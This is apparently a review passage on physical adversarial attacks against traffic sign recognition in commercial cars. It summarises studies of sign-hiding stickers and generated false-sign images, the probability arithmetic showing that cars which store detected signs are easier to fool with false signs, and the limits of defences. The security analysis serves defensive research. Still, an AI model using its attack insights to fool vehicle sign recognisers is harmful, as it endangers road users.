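In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They attacked two publicly available detectors with each of three published methods for hiding signs, printed the resulting patterns, and drove the cars past them on a car park roof in bright sun at 5 miles per hour. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The team tried each one three times.

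Only two of the 30 combinations worked, and both hid a stop sign from the same car on every pass. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies, where the attacks had to transfer only from one research detector to another. Each car recognised the unaltered signs on every pass.

This is good evidence that the published attacks do not work on most cars, but weaker evidence about any particular car. If an attack had a 60% chance of working on each pass, it would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. The tests also cover only attackers who do not have the car's software. Someone who bought the car and studied its recogniser might do better.

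### How stored signs change the odds

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the low success rate and found that most of the cars store the signs they detect. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign. Ordinary tracking would have dropped the sign after a few seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed its position.

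To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed throughout the approach, because a single clear detection is enough to store the sign. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach contains m periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability q. If the periods are independent, the chances of success are

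hiding a sign: qᵐ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

With q = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. In a standard frame-by-frame test, both attacks would succeed 50% of the time.

Wang and colleagues reassessed the three hiding attacks with a more detailed version of this calculation, which used success rates measured at different distances. Even with full access to the detector, an attacker whose method worked in 56.8% of frames had only an estimated 6.6% chance of hiding the sign from a car with such a memory. For the strongest attack, the figures were 87.1% and 45.1%.

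The same arithmetic applies to adversarial training. If it lowered the attack's success rate in each of five periods from 90% to 50%, the chance of hiding the sign in all five would fall from 59% to 3%. A modest improvement in the detector could therefore protect the car much better against hidden signs. Against false signs, even a reduction from 50% to 10% would leave the attacker with a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. Wang and colleagues make the same point about defences in general but do not test any.

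The formulas probably overstate the protection against hiding attacks, because the periods are not independent. A sticker that works against the detector at 30 metres is more likely than average to work at 20. In the car tests, each combination either worked on all three passes or failed on all three, which suggests that success depends more on the match between pattern and detector than on chance.

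The effects of attacks that make the system mistake one sign for another are harder to predict. An attack on a speed-limit sign has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading, but up close if later readings replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues left this for later work, although most of the classifier studies measured this kind of error.

Stored maps can't explain these results, since no map would include temporary signs on a car-park roof. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign recognition. For 12 of them, they found no evidence that the system combined the camera with another source.

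### Pictures that pass for signs

A year later, false signs proved much more effective on real cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that looked like logos or street art but were identified as signs by detectors. They tested a false 5 km/h limit and a false "children crossing" sign on cars from two leading brands, driving past each set-up ten times. The cars displayed the false sign on 97% of passes. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the generated pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90% for pictures of ordinary signs.

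This fits the calculation for cars that store signs, although the attack was also stronger than earlier ones on single frames. The tests covered only two cars and two kinds of sign, so the success rate may not hold for other car models.

The recogniser has to reject something that isn't a sign, as with Sitawarin and colleagues' altered logos, and training on altered signs does not teach it to do this. Detectors already learn from background images, so engineers could also attack those images during training, but Ma and colleagues did not try this. They instead tested ways of detecting or removing patches. The one that stopped the most attacks left the recogniser able to detect only 4% of real signs.

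### From a misreading to a mistake on the road

A detector's mistake doesn't always change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried parts of a pattern that a detector classified as a stop sign, and the vehicle sometimes kept going despite a high rate of false detections.

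The distance at which the detector recognises a false sign may be part of the reason. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, a car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs but never for the signs from earlier attacks. The detector recognised one of the earlier designs only within about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to respond. A test of adversarial training should therefore report at what point in the car's approach the errors occur, as well as how many frames contain them.

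Cars also need to cope with signs that no recogniser could read. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, and that some signs blow over or were never put up. A car that is safe in those cases should also be fairly safe when a sticker hides a sign from the recogniser. They doubt that a classifier is worth having if it resists invisible noise but reads ordinary signs less well. The argument about missing signs applies less well to false ones, because a car that ignores unexpected stop signs would be dangerous too.

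In many cars, the driver is the last check on a misread sign. The European Union requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which informs the driver of the speed limit and responds when the car exceeds it, but the driver can override it. Delegated Regulation 2021/1958 sets the technical requirements and test procedures, which include driving on public roads. A car could do well on the signs along the route and still be easy to fool, because the test involves no search for the sticker or false sign that would do the most harm.

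The vehicle studies can't show whether a manufacturer used adversarial training, because commercial recognisers are closed-source and the cars were attacked from outside. The studies also don't measure how often these cars misread ordinary signs in daily use. Wang and colleagues report a perfect score on unaltered signs, but it comes from three slow passes per sign in good light, so it is weak evidence of how well the cars would read a worn sign on a wet night.
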